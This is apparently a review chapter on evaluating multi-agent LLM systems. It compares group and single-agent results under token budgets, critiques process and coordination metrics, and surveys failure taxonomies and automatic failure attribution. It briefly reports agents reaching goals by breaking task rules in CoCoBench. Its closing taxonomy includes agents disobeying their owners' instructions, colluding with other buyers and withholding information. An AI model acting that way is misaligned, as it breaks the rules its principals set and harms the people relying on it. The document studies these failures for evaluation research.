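The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds in about 45 percent of tasks. The rule is based on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. This interaction is significant before correction (p = 0.004), but not after correction for the number of effects tested (p = 0.084) or for the grouping of the data into six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The direct effect of the single agent's score is positive and remains significant after both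 corrections. This effect means that groups and single agents both tend to do better on tasks that are easy for a single agent, which does not support a threshold.

Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a group would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But they used only 20 tasks from each benchmark, so one task changes a score by 5 percentage points and a typical 95 percent interval extends about 20 points either way. They compared the single agent with the best of four groups, which favors the groups because the highest of four scores is more likely to be high by chance. When the single agent is compared with the average of the four groups, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 combinations. In the three errors, all on Terminal-Bench, the rule predicts a gain but the groups on average do worse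 than the single agent.

Even a useless rule of this kind would tend to look right. If a single agent is unlucky on 20 tasks, its score is too low and the group's gain is too high by the same amount. Yang and Shi derive the size of this effect. Suppose the gain truly changes by β for each point of ability, and a share λ of the variation in single-agent scores reflects real differences and not luck. Under simple assumptions, a regression of the gain on the score then gives a slope of

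λβ − (1 − λ)

If β is zero and λ is 0.9, the slope is −0.1, so strong agents appear to gain less from working in groups even though ability doesn't affect the gain. Yang and Shi avoid this problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks.

There is also some dispute about whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens per trial (4,800). But in their appendix, a single agent gets 10 iterations, a decentralised group gets 27 (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each) and the agents under a centralised orchestrator get 45. Single agents and centralised groups also had almost the same success rate, but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the centralised groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi call the matching looser than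 their own and found no description of a token limit enforced during an episode.

Extra resources would favour the groups, so their losses in planning are, if anything, understated. The finance result is less certain, because some of the 28-point gain may come from the additional turns, and the study does not show what a single agent would achieve with 45 iterations.

### Equal thinking budgets in multi-hop reasoning

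Tran and Kiela controlled the number of reasoning tokens more directly. They compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as who founded the company that built a certain bridge. In the sequential group, a planner divides the question into steps, a different agent works on each step and an aggregator writes the answer. In the debate group, two agents answer and criticise each other, then an aggregator decides. The table shows average accuracy on two datasets with four models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

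| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential group | Debate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

One agent leads on average at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too small for useful reasoning. The groups may do better there because the budget does not count the messages that agents pass on, which can also contain reasoning. The single agent's lead over debate is under one point at the largest budgets. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder dataset, MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering removed much of debate's advantage.

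Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with an argument about lost information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a group derives from C. A result in information theory called the data processing inequality implies that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. An agent that has C could always write the messages itself and then answer as the last agent in the group would. The lowest error rate achievable from C therefore cannot be higher than the lowest achievable from M.

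The argument is valid, but it concerns an ideal reasoner that makes full use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, and a summary can help them even though it contains less information. Tran and Kiela tested this at a budget of 1,000 tokens by corrupting the context. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70 percent the sequential group was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

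The argument also assumes that the group's messages derive entirely from information the single agent already has. In the finance task, three agents open different documents, so their messages can contain facts that a single agent has not found. The inequality does not apply there, so a gain in finance is compatible with a loss in multi-hop reasoning.

### Serving customers under a token limit

Customers in τ²-bench reveal what they want one message at a time, so the work is hard to divide in advance. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a group of three, made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor. They first ran the single agent without a limit and found the number of written tokens that three quarters of its episodes stayed within. They then gave each group episode four times that number, which was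 more than the single agent needed in any of these calibration episodes.

The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Its average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45 percent, where Kim and colleagues' rule predicts a gain, but the group scored 13 and 22 points lower. About a third of group episodes ran out of tokens, and these accounted for 74 percent of the average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in those two combinations, one group matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower.

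A serious flaw limits what we can conclude from this. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools, and it often ordered actions that did not exist. Only 25 percent of its orders to change a record were carried out exactly as issued, while Yang and Shi had set a standard of 90 percent before the study. Showing it the definitions raised the share to 72 percent in a small trial, but they did not repeat the study with this change.

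One comparison used a single agent that planned and reviewed each action under the group's token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the telephone tasks, this agent succeeded in 36 percent of episodes, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary single agent and 12 percent for the group. Planning and reviewing therefore did not cause the group's lower success rate. The cause could be the division of work or the missing tool definitions, since the single agent that planned and reviewed could see the tools.

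The choice of model to play the simulated customer can matter as much as the architecture. In the one combination that ended in a tie, the group led by 10 points when a different model played the customer. The study therefore casts doubt on applying the 45 percent rule to customer service, but two combinations and one poorly informed orchestrator are not enough to refute it.

### MAC-Bench

Many benchmarks contain little work for a group to share. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 98 percent consisted mainly of steps that had to be done in order. They designed each MAC-Bench task to have 3 to 10 substantial parts that depend on each other. If groups have an advantage in interdependent work, it should appear on MAC-Bench.

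One study compared a single agent with four existing multi-agent systems on two models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash, both with reasoning mode off. Three of the systems made less progress than the single agent on both models. The fourth, Meta-Team, made more progress, with 22.6 percent against the single agent's 17.7 percent on GPT-6 Luna and 23.9 percent against 21.9 percent on DeepSeek-Flash.

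Meta-Team's 2.0-point lead with DeepSeek-Flash has a 95 percent interval from −6.1 to 10.1, so it could easily be chance. Meta-Team did better on 15 tasks, worse on 13 and the same on 20. It had also adapted its teams on separate practice tasks beforehand, and the test's token limit did not cover that work. Meta-Team resolved three of the 48 tasks with GPT-6 Luna and two with DeepSeek-Flash, while the single agent resolved two and three respectively, so each resolved five in total.

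In one recorded set of runs, the token limit ended 34 of the single agent's 48 episodes and 35 to 44 of each group's. The results therefore measure how far each system gets before its tokens run out, and a larger limit might change the order. Chen and colleagues ran each system once per task on each model, so their results also don't show how much scores would vary between repeated runs.

### When groups win

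The case for a group is strongest when agents can collect different information at the same time, and finance is the clearest example. In Kim and colleagues' tests of newer models, the best group also beat a single agent at web research, by 7 percent with GPT-5.2, 39 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 41 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Their equation had predicted that the hybrid architecture would be best for all three models, but a centralised or decentralised group did better each time. The web research gains come from the same loosely matched budgets as the finance result, so they are weaker evidence that a group is worth its cost than that it can find more information.

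Groups can also help a weak agent. GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 software tasks alone, while each of the four kinds of group solved between five and seven. The losses in customer service show that this does not hold for every task. A group may also help when a single agent's context is corrupted, but in Tran and Kiela's tests the corruption had to be severe.

The evidence favours using one agent when that agent can hold all the relevant information and each step depends on the last. This evidence is weaker for the strongest models of late 2026, because the four studies used older or smaller models or turned reasoning off. None of them compared systems at equal elapsed time, so they do not show whether a group is better for someone willing to pay more for a faster answer.

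## Process metrics: progress, communication and contribution

When the login team fails, its task score does not show whether the tester missed the fault, reported it to the wrong agent or reported it to a coder that ignored it. Process metrics are meant to help developers find out which of these happened so they can improve the team. Kim and colleagues' overhead and error amplification metrics measure the extra work and errors that coordination adds. Other process metrics measure how far a group got, how its agents communicated and which of them contributed to the result.

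### Milestones and shared credit

*MultiAgentBench* scores progress, communication and planning in six scenarios. In four, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building a structure in Minecraft, diagnosing a faulty database or writing software. The other two are the party game Werewolf and bargaining over resources.

Each task has a series of milestones, such as a first complete draft of a proposal's five key questions. During the episode, a language model decides which milestones the group has reached and records which agents contributed to each. An agent's key performance indicator (KPI) is the share of all milestones to which it contributed. If there are N agents and M milestones, and agent j contributed to n(j) of them, the KPI of the whole group is the average:

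KPI = (n(1) + n(2) + … + n(N)) / (N × M)

Suppose four agents work on a task with four milestones. If each agent completes one milestone alone, the KPI is 4/16, or 0.25. If all four contribute to every milestone, it is 16/16, or 1.0. If all four work together to reach two milestones but never reach the others, it is 8/16, or 0.5, twice the score of the group that reached all four by working separately.

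The KPI therefore mostly measures how many agents took part in each step, which also affects comparisons between groups of different sizes. In research tasks with one, three, five and seven agents, the KPI fell as the number of agents rose, which the paper attributes to the growing complexity of collaboration. But the KPI could fall even if the agents coordinated flawlessly, because one agent that reaches every milestone scores 1, while seven agents that split the same milestones without overlap score 1/7, or 0.14.

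An LLM judge reads the agents' messages and plans and scores communication and planning, each out of five. The coordination score is the average of the two, multiplied by 20 in the published results. The table shows two of the scenarios, with models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Minecraft, task | Minecraft, coordination | Coding, task | Coding, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.60 | 61.50 | 65.10 | 66.30 |
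| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 75.00 | 62.10 | 67.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12 | 54.40 | 59.90 | 67.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.15 | 69.00 | 56.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.05 | 63.60 | 55.50 | 76.20 |

In Minecraft, the groups running on Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score, 75.00 (3.75 out of 5), but built almost nothing. A judge that reads plans and messages can give a high score to a sensible plan that the agents fail to carry out. In coding, ranking by coordination score exactly reverses the ranking by task score.

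The paper nevertheless calls the coordination score a good indicator of task success, because the same model leads on both in three scenarios. In its own figures, this happens in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. With five models and six scenarios, we would expect the same model to lead on both in about one scenario by chance.

### When each agent has part of the information

Communication can be evaluated without a judge rating the messages if the task requires communication and has an exact answer. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for each of 30 computing problems evenly among 2 to 100 agents. At Level I, the agents might look for the largest number in a list, so each needs to report only the largest number in its own part. Level II problems depend mainly on the data of neighbouring agents. At Level III, which includes problems such as sorting the whole list,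 any agent may need data from any other. The agents decide what to share and with whom.

Success, S, is the share of agents that submit exactly the right answer, and an episode counts as successful only if every agent does (S = 1). Partial quality, P, gives credit for answers that are nearly right. In sorting, for instance, P is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence as a fraction of the whole list. The gap P − S is meant to isolate the loss from agents failing to combine information, as opposed to failing to exchange it.

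| DeepSeek-V3.1 | S | P | P − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 62.0% | 88.0% | 26.0 points |
| Level II | 35.1% | 59.7% | 24.6 points |
| Level III | 11.7% | 27.9% | 16.2 points |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate, at 36.9 percent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B at 8.2 percent. These rates seem to be average shares of correct agents rather than of unanimous episodes. For example, DeepSeek's 85.0 percent rate for pairs at Level I would otherwise mean 25.5 unanimous episodes out of 30.

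The gap does not separate the two kinds of failure as cleanly as intended. Suppose twenty agents are sorting a list and one never sends its numbers. The other nineteen can still perfectly sort the numbers they have, in which case the run scores about 0.95 for quality and zero for success. The whole gap comes from a missing message. At Level I, P is the share of agents whose answers are within a tolerance of the truth, so the gap there shows only that many answers were close.

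The message logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 episodes. In 37.2 percent, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough others, and in 28.6 percent they had all the data but calculated wrongly. Missing information was therefore at least as common as faulty reasoning.

Testing a single agent with all the data helps estimate how much of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Using GPT-OSS-120B, a single agent solved 80.0 percent of Level III problems with the amount of data meant for two agents, while pairs solved 41.0 percent. With the amount meant for 50 agents, the single agent solved 26.7 percent and the group solved none. Larger groups always received more data in total, so some of their decline comes from the larger problem.

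### How much agents communicate

Messages are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues define communication density as the total number of messages divided by N(N − 1), the number of one-way links between N agents. For DeepSeek, density fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100, and they conclude that agents interact less as their need for interaction grows.

But an agent in a group of 100 has 99 possible recipients, so a density of 0.14 means about 14 messages per agent, compared with fewer than three in a pair. Not every problem needs a high density either. To find the largest number in a list, 99 agents can report to one and receive the answer back. This takes 198 messages, a density of 0.02.

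In AgentWorld, Shu and colleagues' role-playing game, teams that sent more messages did not consistently succeed more often. GPT-5 Mini teams sent 44.1 messages per task and succeeded in 36 percent of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash teams sent 11.0 and succeeded in 52 percent, while DeepSeek R1-70B teams sent 7.5 and succeeded in 20 percent.

Communication still affected success. When Shu and colleagues switched off the chat for Gemini 3 Flash, success was only 22.9 percent. Giving the agents a human-written plan instead did not make up for the loss, and success was 17.6 percent. When one agent could read every message and direct the team, success was 60.0 percent, which the paper compares with the ordinary team's 52.0 percent on all 100 tasks.

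The figures of 22.9 and 60.0 percent would correspond to 8 and 21 successes on a smaller set of 35 tasks that the paper uses for other tests. The ordinary team succeeded on 19 of those tasks (54.3 percent). If both figures come from this set, the team had 11 fewer successes with the chat switched off and only two more with the all-seeing coordinator.

### Which actions contributed to success

A message count doesn't distinguish useful warnings from idle chatter. Shu and colleagues try to separate them by measuring the fraction of actions that contributed to success, which they call causal collaboration effectiveness. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff from a bead and five sticks. GPT-4.1 reads the trace and marks the action that achieved the goal, in this case the wizard crafting the staff. It then works backwards round by round, marking every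 action that enabled one it has already marked. For example, the wizard could craft the staff because the woodworker had carved the sticks, and the woodworker could carve them because the lumberjack had delivered logs. The marks also show what share of each agent's own actions contributed, which would reveal whether one member did everything.

The method depends on GPT-4.1 correctly identifying what enabled what. The model does this by reading, and nobody replays the game without the action in question. If two lumberjacks each deliver enough logs for the staff, the model will probably mark both deliveries, though the team needed only one. A test that removed one delivery at a time would mark neither, because the other would still be enough.

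GPT-4.1 is also instructed to mark any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound. The tracing continues from every marked action, so one irrelevant message can also bring in the actions that led to it, contrary to their argument that a wrongly marked action adds only one to the count.

The method can also miss real contributions. To save computation, it can skip pairs of actions that are far apart in time or that involve different resources, places or channels, so it may never connect a warning in round 2 to an agent avoiding a monster in round 30. An avoided mistake may also leave no action in the trace to connect the warning to.

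A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 judgements, a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Judges from three companies ranked the four tested models in the same order. This suggests the ranking is repeatable, but the judges could all overlook the same things.

Replaying episodes without a given message would test its effect more directly, but this is rare and takes much more compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 works, of which only two assign credit to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message.

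### Success without good coordination, and the reverse

An evaluator can count some coordination failures, such as two agents reaching for the same knife, from a log without a judge. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of two to four agents on 897 simulated household tasks. Each task centres on one of four coordination problems, and the simulator's log contains everything needed to score how the team handled it.

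| Problem | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work | Putting groceries away | min(1, M*/M) |
| Keeping to an order | Filling a cabinet before closing it | g(1 − v/n) |
| Sharing a tool | Slicing several foods with one knife | (1 − c/a) × min(1, M*/L) |
| Handing things over | Passing objects across a table | 1 − min(1, (o + w)/h) |

M is the time the team took, and M* is the time in a reference plan. The number of operations that had to follow an order is n, and v is the number that violated it. The value of g is 1 if the team broke no rules and 0.5 if it broke any. The number of attempts to take the shared tool is a, and c is the number that collided with another agent's attempt. L is the number of steps the team carried out. The number of successful handovers is h, o is the number of times the table was too full, and w is the number of times an agent waited at an empty table.

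The legal-plan rate is the share of episodes in which the agents' plan respected the task's constraints. The table compares this rate with success for five of the eleven models tested.

| Model | Task success | Coordination score | Legal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% | 0.90 | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 0.87 | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.1% | 0.70 | 56.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 0.71 | 47.2% |
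| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 0.57 | 13.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the goal more often than it made a legal plan, so it succeeded by breaking the rules in at least 16 percent of episodes. Claude Opus 4.8 made a legal plan but still failed in at least 18 percent. On tasks that required dividing the work, Haiku teams succeeded 89.4 percent of the time but had a coordination score of only 0.48, which means they typically took about twice as long as the reference plan.

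A team can also get a high coordination score by doing very little. On the shared-knife tasks, Cosmos3-Nano-16B scored 0.86 for coordination with a success rate of 1.7 percent. Under the formula, a team would get the maximum score if one agent picked up the knife once and everyone then stopped, because there would be no collisions and the episode would be short. Chen and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with task success.

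In the cooking game Overcooked, too, agents can succeed at the task without coordinating well. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 study, tests pairs of agents in kitchens where they must cooperate and in others where either agent could complete the order alone. Across three families of models, pairs with high success often repeated actions, answered their partner's requests late or not at all, and needed corrections from the program that checks their moves. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Having the agents reason about their partner's beliefs and goals improved some measures but did not reliably remove these failures.

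Part of the waste may come from agents losing track of the recipe. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), the benchmark this study extends, agents more often made requests too early or repeated old ones in the later stages of a task. *Who Is Helping Whom?* paired AI agents with human players and with models of human players, and found that teams with high rewards could have consistently low interdependence, meaning that the partners' actions seldom relied on each other. Low interdependence is not always a fault, because a cook who can prepare the soup just as quickly alone has little reason to involve the other.

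### Influence and premature agreement in debates

A debate about where to build a road has no final state to check, so evaluators may only be able to score the process. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had agents argue about city planning and politics for up to five rounds. In each round, every agent gives its position on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and an LLM judge rates its reasoning from 0 to 1. Engagement is the average change in position, weighted by the judge's rating. Responsiveness measures how often agents move towards the rest of the group.

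An agent gains influence whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round. If p(a) is agent a's share of all the influence in a group of A agents, then

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A,  where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Asymmetry is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. The measure uses only the agents' positions, so if two agents are at 2 and a third moves from −2 to 1, the first two get equal credit for the move, even if only one of them gave a reason.

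Balance is meant to detect premature agreement. It compares the largest fall in the spread of positions in any single round with the total fall over the debate:

balance = (1 − largest fall / total fall) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

The spread is the standard deviation of the positions, T is the number of rounds, and V counts how often the spread switches between shrinking and growing. If the spread goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the balance is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67. If it drops from 1.6 to 0.4 in one round and stays there, the balance is 0. But if no agent changes position, the falls in the numerator and denominator are both 0, and the small constant that Pitre and colleagues add to the denominator makes the balance a perfect 1. The balance therefore makes sense only alongside engagement, which would be 0 in such a debate.

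Pitre and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to the right faults by prompting agents to misbehave. One dominating agent worsened the asymmetry measure by 83 percent and balance by 29 percent, while forced early agreement reduced balance by 76 percent. They also asked people to choose the better of two debates. The average of the four process measures favoured the debate that people preferred in 70 to 75 percent of pairs, compared with 56 to 63 percent for an LLM judge and 51 to 57 percent when judging by whether the agents reached consensus. However, the raters were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which accounts for some of their agreement with the process measures.

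### Populations of thousands

When a system has thousands of agents, evaluators have to rely on automatic measures of the whole population. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analysed about three weeks of activity in early 2026 by 90,704 agents on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post. It grouped the agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions, and 93.5 percent fell into a single group with little activity.

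One study tracked the spread of information by looking for phrases of two to five words that appeared in more than one agent's posts, and found 10,323 such cascades. A shared two-word phrase is weak evidence that one agent got information from another, since agents discussing the same subject will use many of the same words.

Yee and Koh also looked for joint problem solving. Of 60,045 technical threads, 164 had at least three agents, five comments and 30 minutes of discussion. They scored each of the 164 from 0 to 1, with up to 0.3 for containing code, 0.3 for the tone and length of the comments, 0.2 for including tests and 0.2 for valid Python syntax. Only 6.7 percent reached the threshold of 0.5, and their average score was 0.88 standard deviations below the average for comparable threads with a single agent.

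This result is weak evidence of how well the agents solved problems. A thread without code can score at most about 0.3, so agents that solved a problem in words would have counted as failing. Longer comments could also raise a thread's score without helping anyone. Yee and Koh add that the threads with several agents may have been about harder problems.

### Whether process scores add information

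The main objection to process metrics is that they may reward talk rather than results. MultiAgentBench gave a high coordination score to groups that built almost nothing, and its KPI rises when agents join in on work that one of them could have done. A developer who selected or trained agents on such scores might get agents that merely look cooperative. The objection is weaker for counts of specific events, such as collisions over a knife, but the Cosmos result shows that even these can favour inactivity.

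Process scores can distinguish systems with similar task success. *ForestBench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) compared six multi-agent systems on 844 questions and tasks. It turned each trace into a graph of how information passed from one action to another, then measured the graph's similarity to ten graphs from successful runs on the same question. Accuracy ranged from 0.531 to 0.569 across the systems, while the similarity score ranged from 0.316 to 0.421.

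These systems organised their work differently, but a higher similarity score is not necessarily better. The debate system had the lowest similarity score of the six and the highest accuracy. On software repair, where successful runs more often involved review and revision, it had the highest similarity score.

Pitre and colleagues found more direct evidence when they also ran their debates on 100 multiple-choice questions, using models from 2024. The average process score had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for an LLM judge's score and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When most agents started with a wrong answer, 74 percent of debates with high process scores ended with the right one, compared with 40 percent of debates with low scores.

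Part of that difference is expected, because a group that starts out wrong usually has to change its answers to recover, and the engagement score rises when answers change. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so a developer who pushed these scores up could make the answers worse.

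## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

A low process score may show that the login team worked badly, but a developer who wants to fix it needs to know what went wrong, at which step, and which agent was responsible. People can work this out by reading the trace, but traces are long and several agents may have made mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried to standardise failure types and automate the search for the cause.

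### The MAST taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes. They started with more than 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which simulate software companies. The annotators had no preset list of failures, so they described each problem in their own words and grouped similar descriptions until they found no new kinds of problem in further traces. This took each annotator more than 20 hours.

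Three annotators then labeled the same traces to check whether they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of labels on which two raters agree and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.24 on the first five traces. After the annotators revised the definitions, it was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of these two values, so it appears to be based on ten traces. Kappa was 0.79 on traces from two systems that were not used to build the list.

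OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces, bringing the total to more than 200. It matched the human labels 94 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.77), but missed 23 percent of the failures that people had marked. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a judge can often agree with people just by marking a mode as absent.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|---|
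| Specification (41.8%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.0% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 0.5% |
| | Repeating steps needlessly | 17.1% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% |
| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.3% |
| | Assuming something instead of asking | 11.7% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.2% |
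| | Withholding information | 1.7% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% |
| Verification (21.3%) | Ending too early | 7.8% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 6.8% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 6.7% |

The shares add up to 100 percent, so they show how common each mode is among the failures found, not how many episodes failed because of it. The shares also depend on the systems and tasks. Ignoring another agent's input is almost absent here, but it was the most common cause of failure among the coding pairs in CooperBench. Cemri and colleagues have since published a larger set of 1,642 traces, also labelled by a language model.

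Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to choose two repairs for ChatDev, keeping the same model and user prompts. Clearer role descriptions for the agents raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check against the task's goals raised it by 15.6. These gains would equal three and five more successes in 32 tasks. The paper gives ChatDev's original success rate as 33 percent in one place and implies 25 percent in another, but in either case ChatDev still failed more than half the time with the better repair.

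Cemri and colleagues infer that many failures come from system design and that better models alone will not remove them. The repairs show that design matters, but they are weaker evidence that better models would not be enough, because the traces came from GPT-4o and other models of that period.

MAST also leaves out many failures that developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a list of 65 failure types, drawn partly from problems reported on GitHub. Of the GitHub failures, 63 percent belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. However, MAST makes finer distinctions than the list does about coordination between agents.

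### The earliest error and the last chance to catch it

A failure's type does not identify which agent caused it. In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor had supplied the wrong username, but the phone agent had the information to correct it.

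Automatic failure attribution means giving a program a failed trace and having it name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Let τ be the trace of an episode, with Z(τ) = 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. Call the new trace τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

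Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If a trace contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. An invented episode of the login repair shows how much the attribution depends on this rule.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Reads the bug report, which says that the site accepts both empty and missing passwords |
| 2 | Planner | Tells the coder to reject empty passwords, without mentioning missing ones |
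| 3 | Coder | Adds a check that rejects empty passwords but still accepts missing ones |
| 4 | Tester | Has the full bug report, but tests only an empty password and reports success, which ends the episode |

The visible error is in the coder's edit, but the coder did what the planner asked. Under the earliest-error rule, the planner is responsible at step 2, because a complete instruction would have led to a complete repair. If responsibility instead falls on the last agent that could have caught the error, the tester is responsible at step 4, because it could have tried a missing password and sent the work back.

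The two answers suggest different repairs. A developer who blames the planner might have it copy every requirement into its instructions. One who blames the tester might have it test every case in the bug report, which would also catch the coder's own mistakes. Cemri and colleagues prefer to assign a failure to its origin, even when a verifier should have caught it. By contrast, *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes a method that reruns episodes from different steps and picks the latest one with a significant effect on the outcome.

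The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If this means that every later action is right, even a harmless slip at step 1 would count as decisive, because the task would succeed once it was corrected. If real agents continue from the corrected step, they may make a new mistake, so the correction leads to success only with some probability.

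### How well models find the culprit

To test automatic attribution, Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web research and other tools. Most of the failures came from teams that an algorithm had designed, each for a single question, and their traces had at most ten steps. The others came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents, whose traces had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

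In the main tests, GPT-4o read the whole trace at once, read it one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results for the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
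| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline results, 53.5 percent accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2 percent in identifying the step, come from different methods, and no method was good at both. Reading the whole trace helped GPT-4o name the agent, but the model picked the step less accurately than random guessing would. Even the best method for steps beat guessing by less than three percentage points, and on the longest traces all three methods had step accuracy close to zero.

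These diagnoses are more useful when a developer has many failures from the same system. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible, so a developer could learn which agent to improve first even though most of them were wrong about individual failures.

Newer models do better but still usually choose the wrong step. In *DeFA* (2026), three models reading one step at a time named the correct agent in 41 to 47 percent of all 184 Who&When failures and the correct step in 22 to 27 percent. GPT-4o's step accuracy in 2025, also pooled across all the failures, was about 16 percent, and a random guess would have scored about 14. The newer models came within three steps of the error in about 60 percent of cases.

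Reported scores are higher for specialised methods. The method in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) found the correct step in 80 percent of cases and the correct agent in 87 percent. But the test used only 30 of the short traces, and the method could select a region, averaging about two steps, that counted as correct if it contained the error. A random region of that size would contain the error about 40 percent of the time. In the same test, a baseline called LastError-Point never found the labelled step. If it picks the last error, as its name suggests, this is expected, because the benchmark labels the earliest error.

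Identifying the step where a failure occurred is still harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy in its comparison for both kinds of team, but every method tested was markedly worse at identifying steps than agents. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small model, and many of its predictions for the long traces were more than 30 steps from the error.

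A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, depends less on annotators' opinions. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, though inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

### Agents with separate owners

In the login team, everyone works for the same company and a developer can read the whole trace. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations and cannot see each other's files. From more than 2,500 runs in settings such as legal work, customer records and contract negotiation, they derived 20 failure modes in four categories:

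- Discovery and delegation: an agent does not find out what another can do, or passes on a task with its limits changed, such as a missing price ceiling.
- Grounding and consistency: an agent acts on a false picture of what another holds, or their records of the same deal disagree.
- Verification: an agent relies on another's claim without checking it.
- Conduct and fidelity: an agent breaks the rules of the interaction or its owner's instructions, for example by colluding with other buyers.

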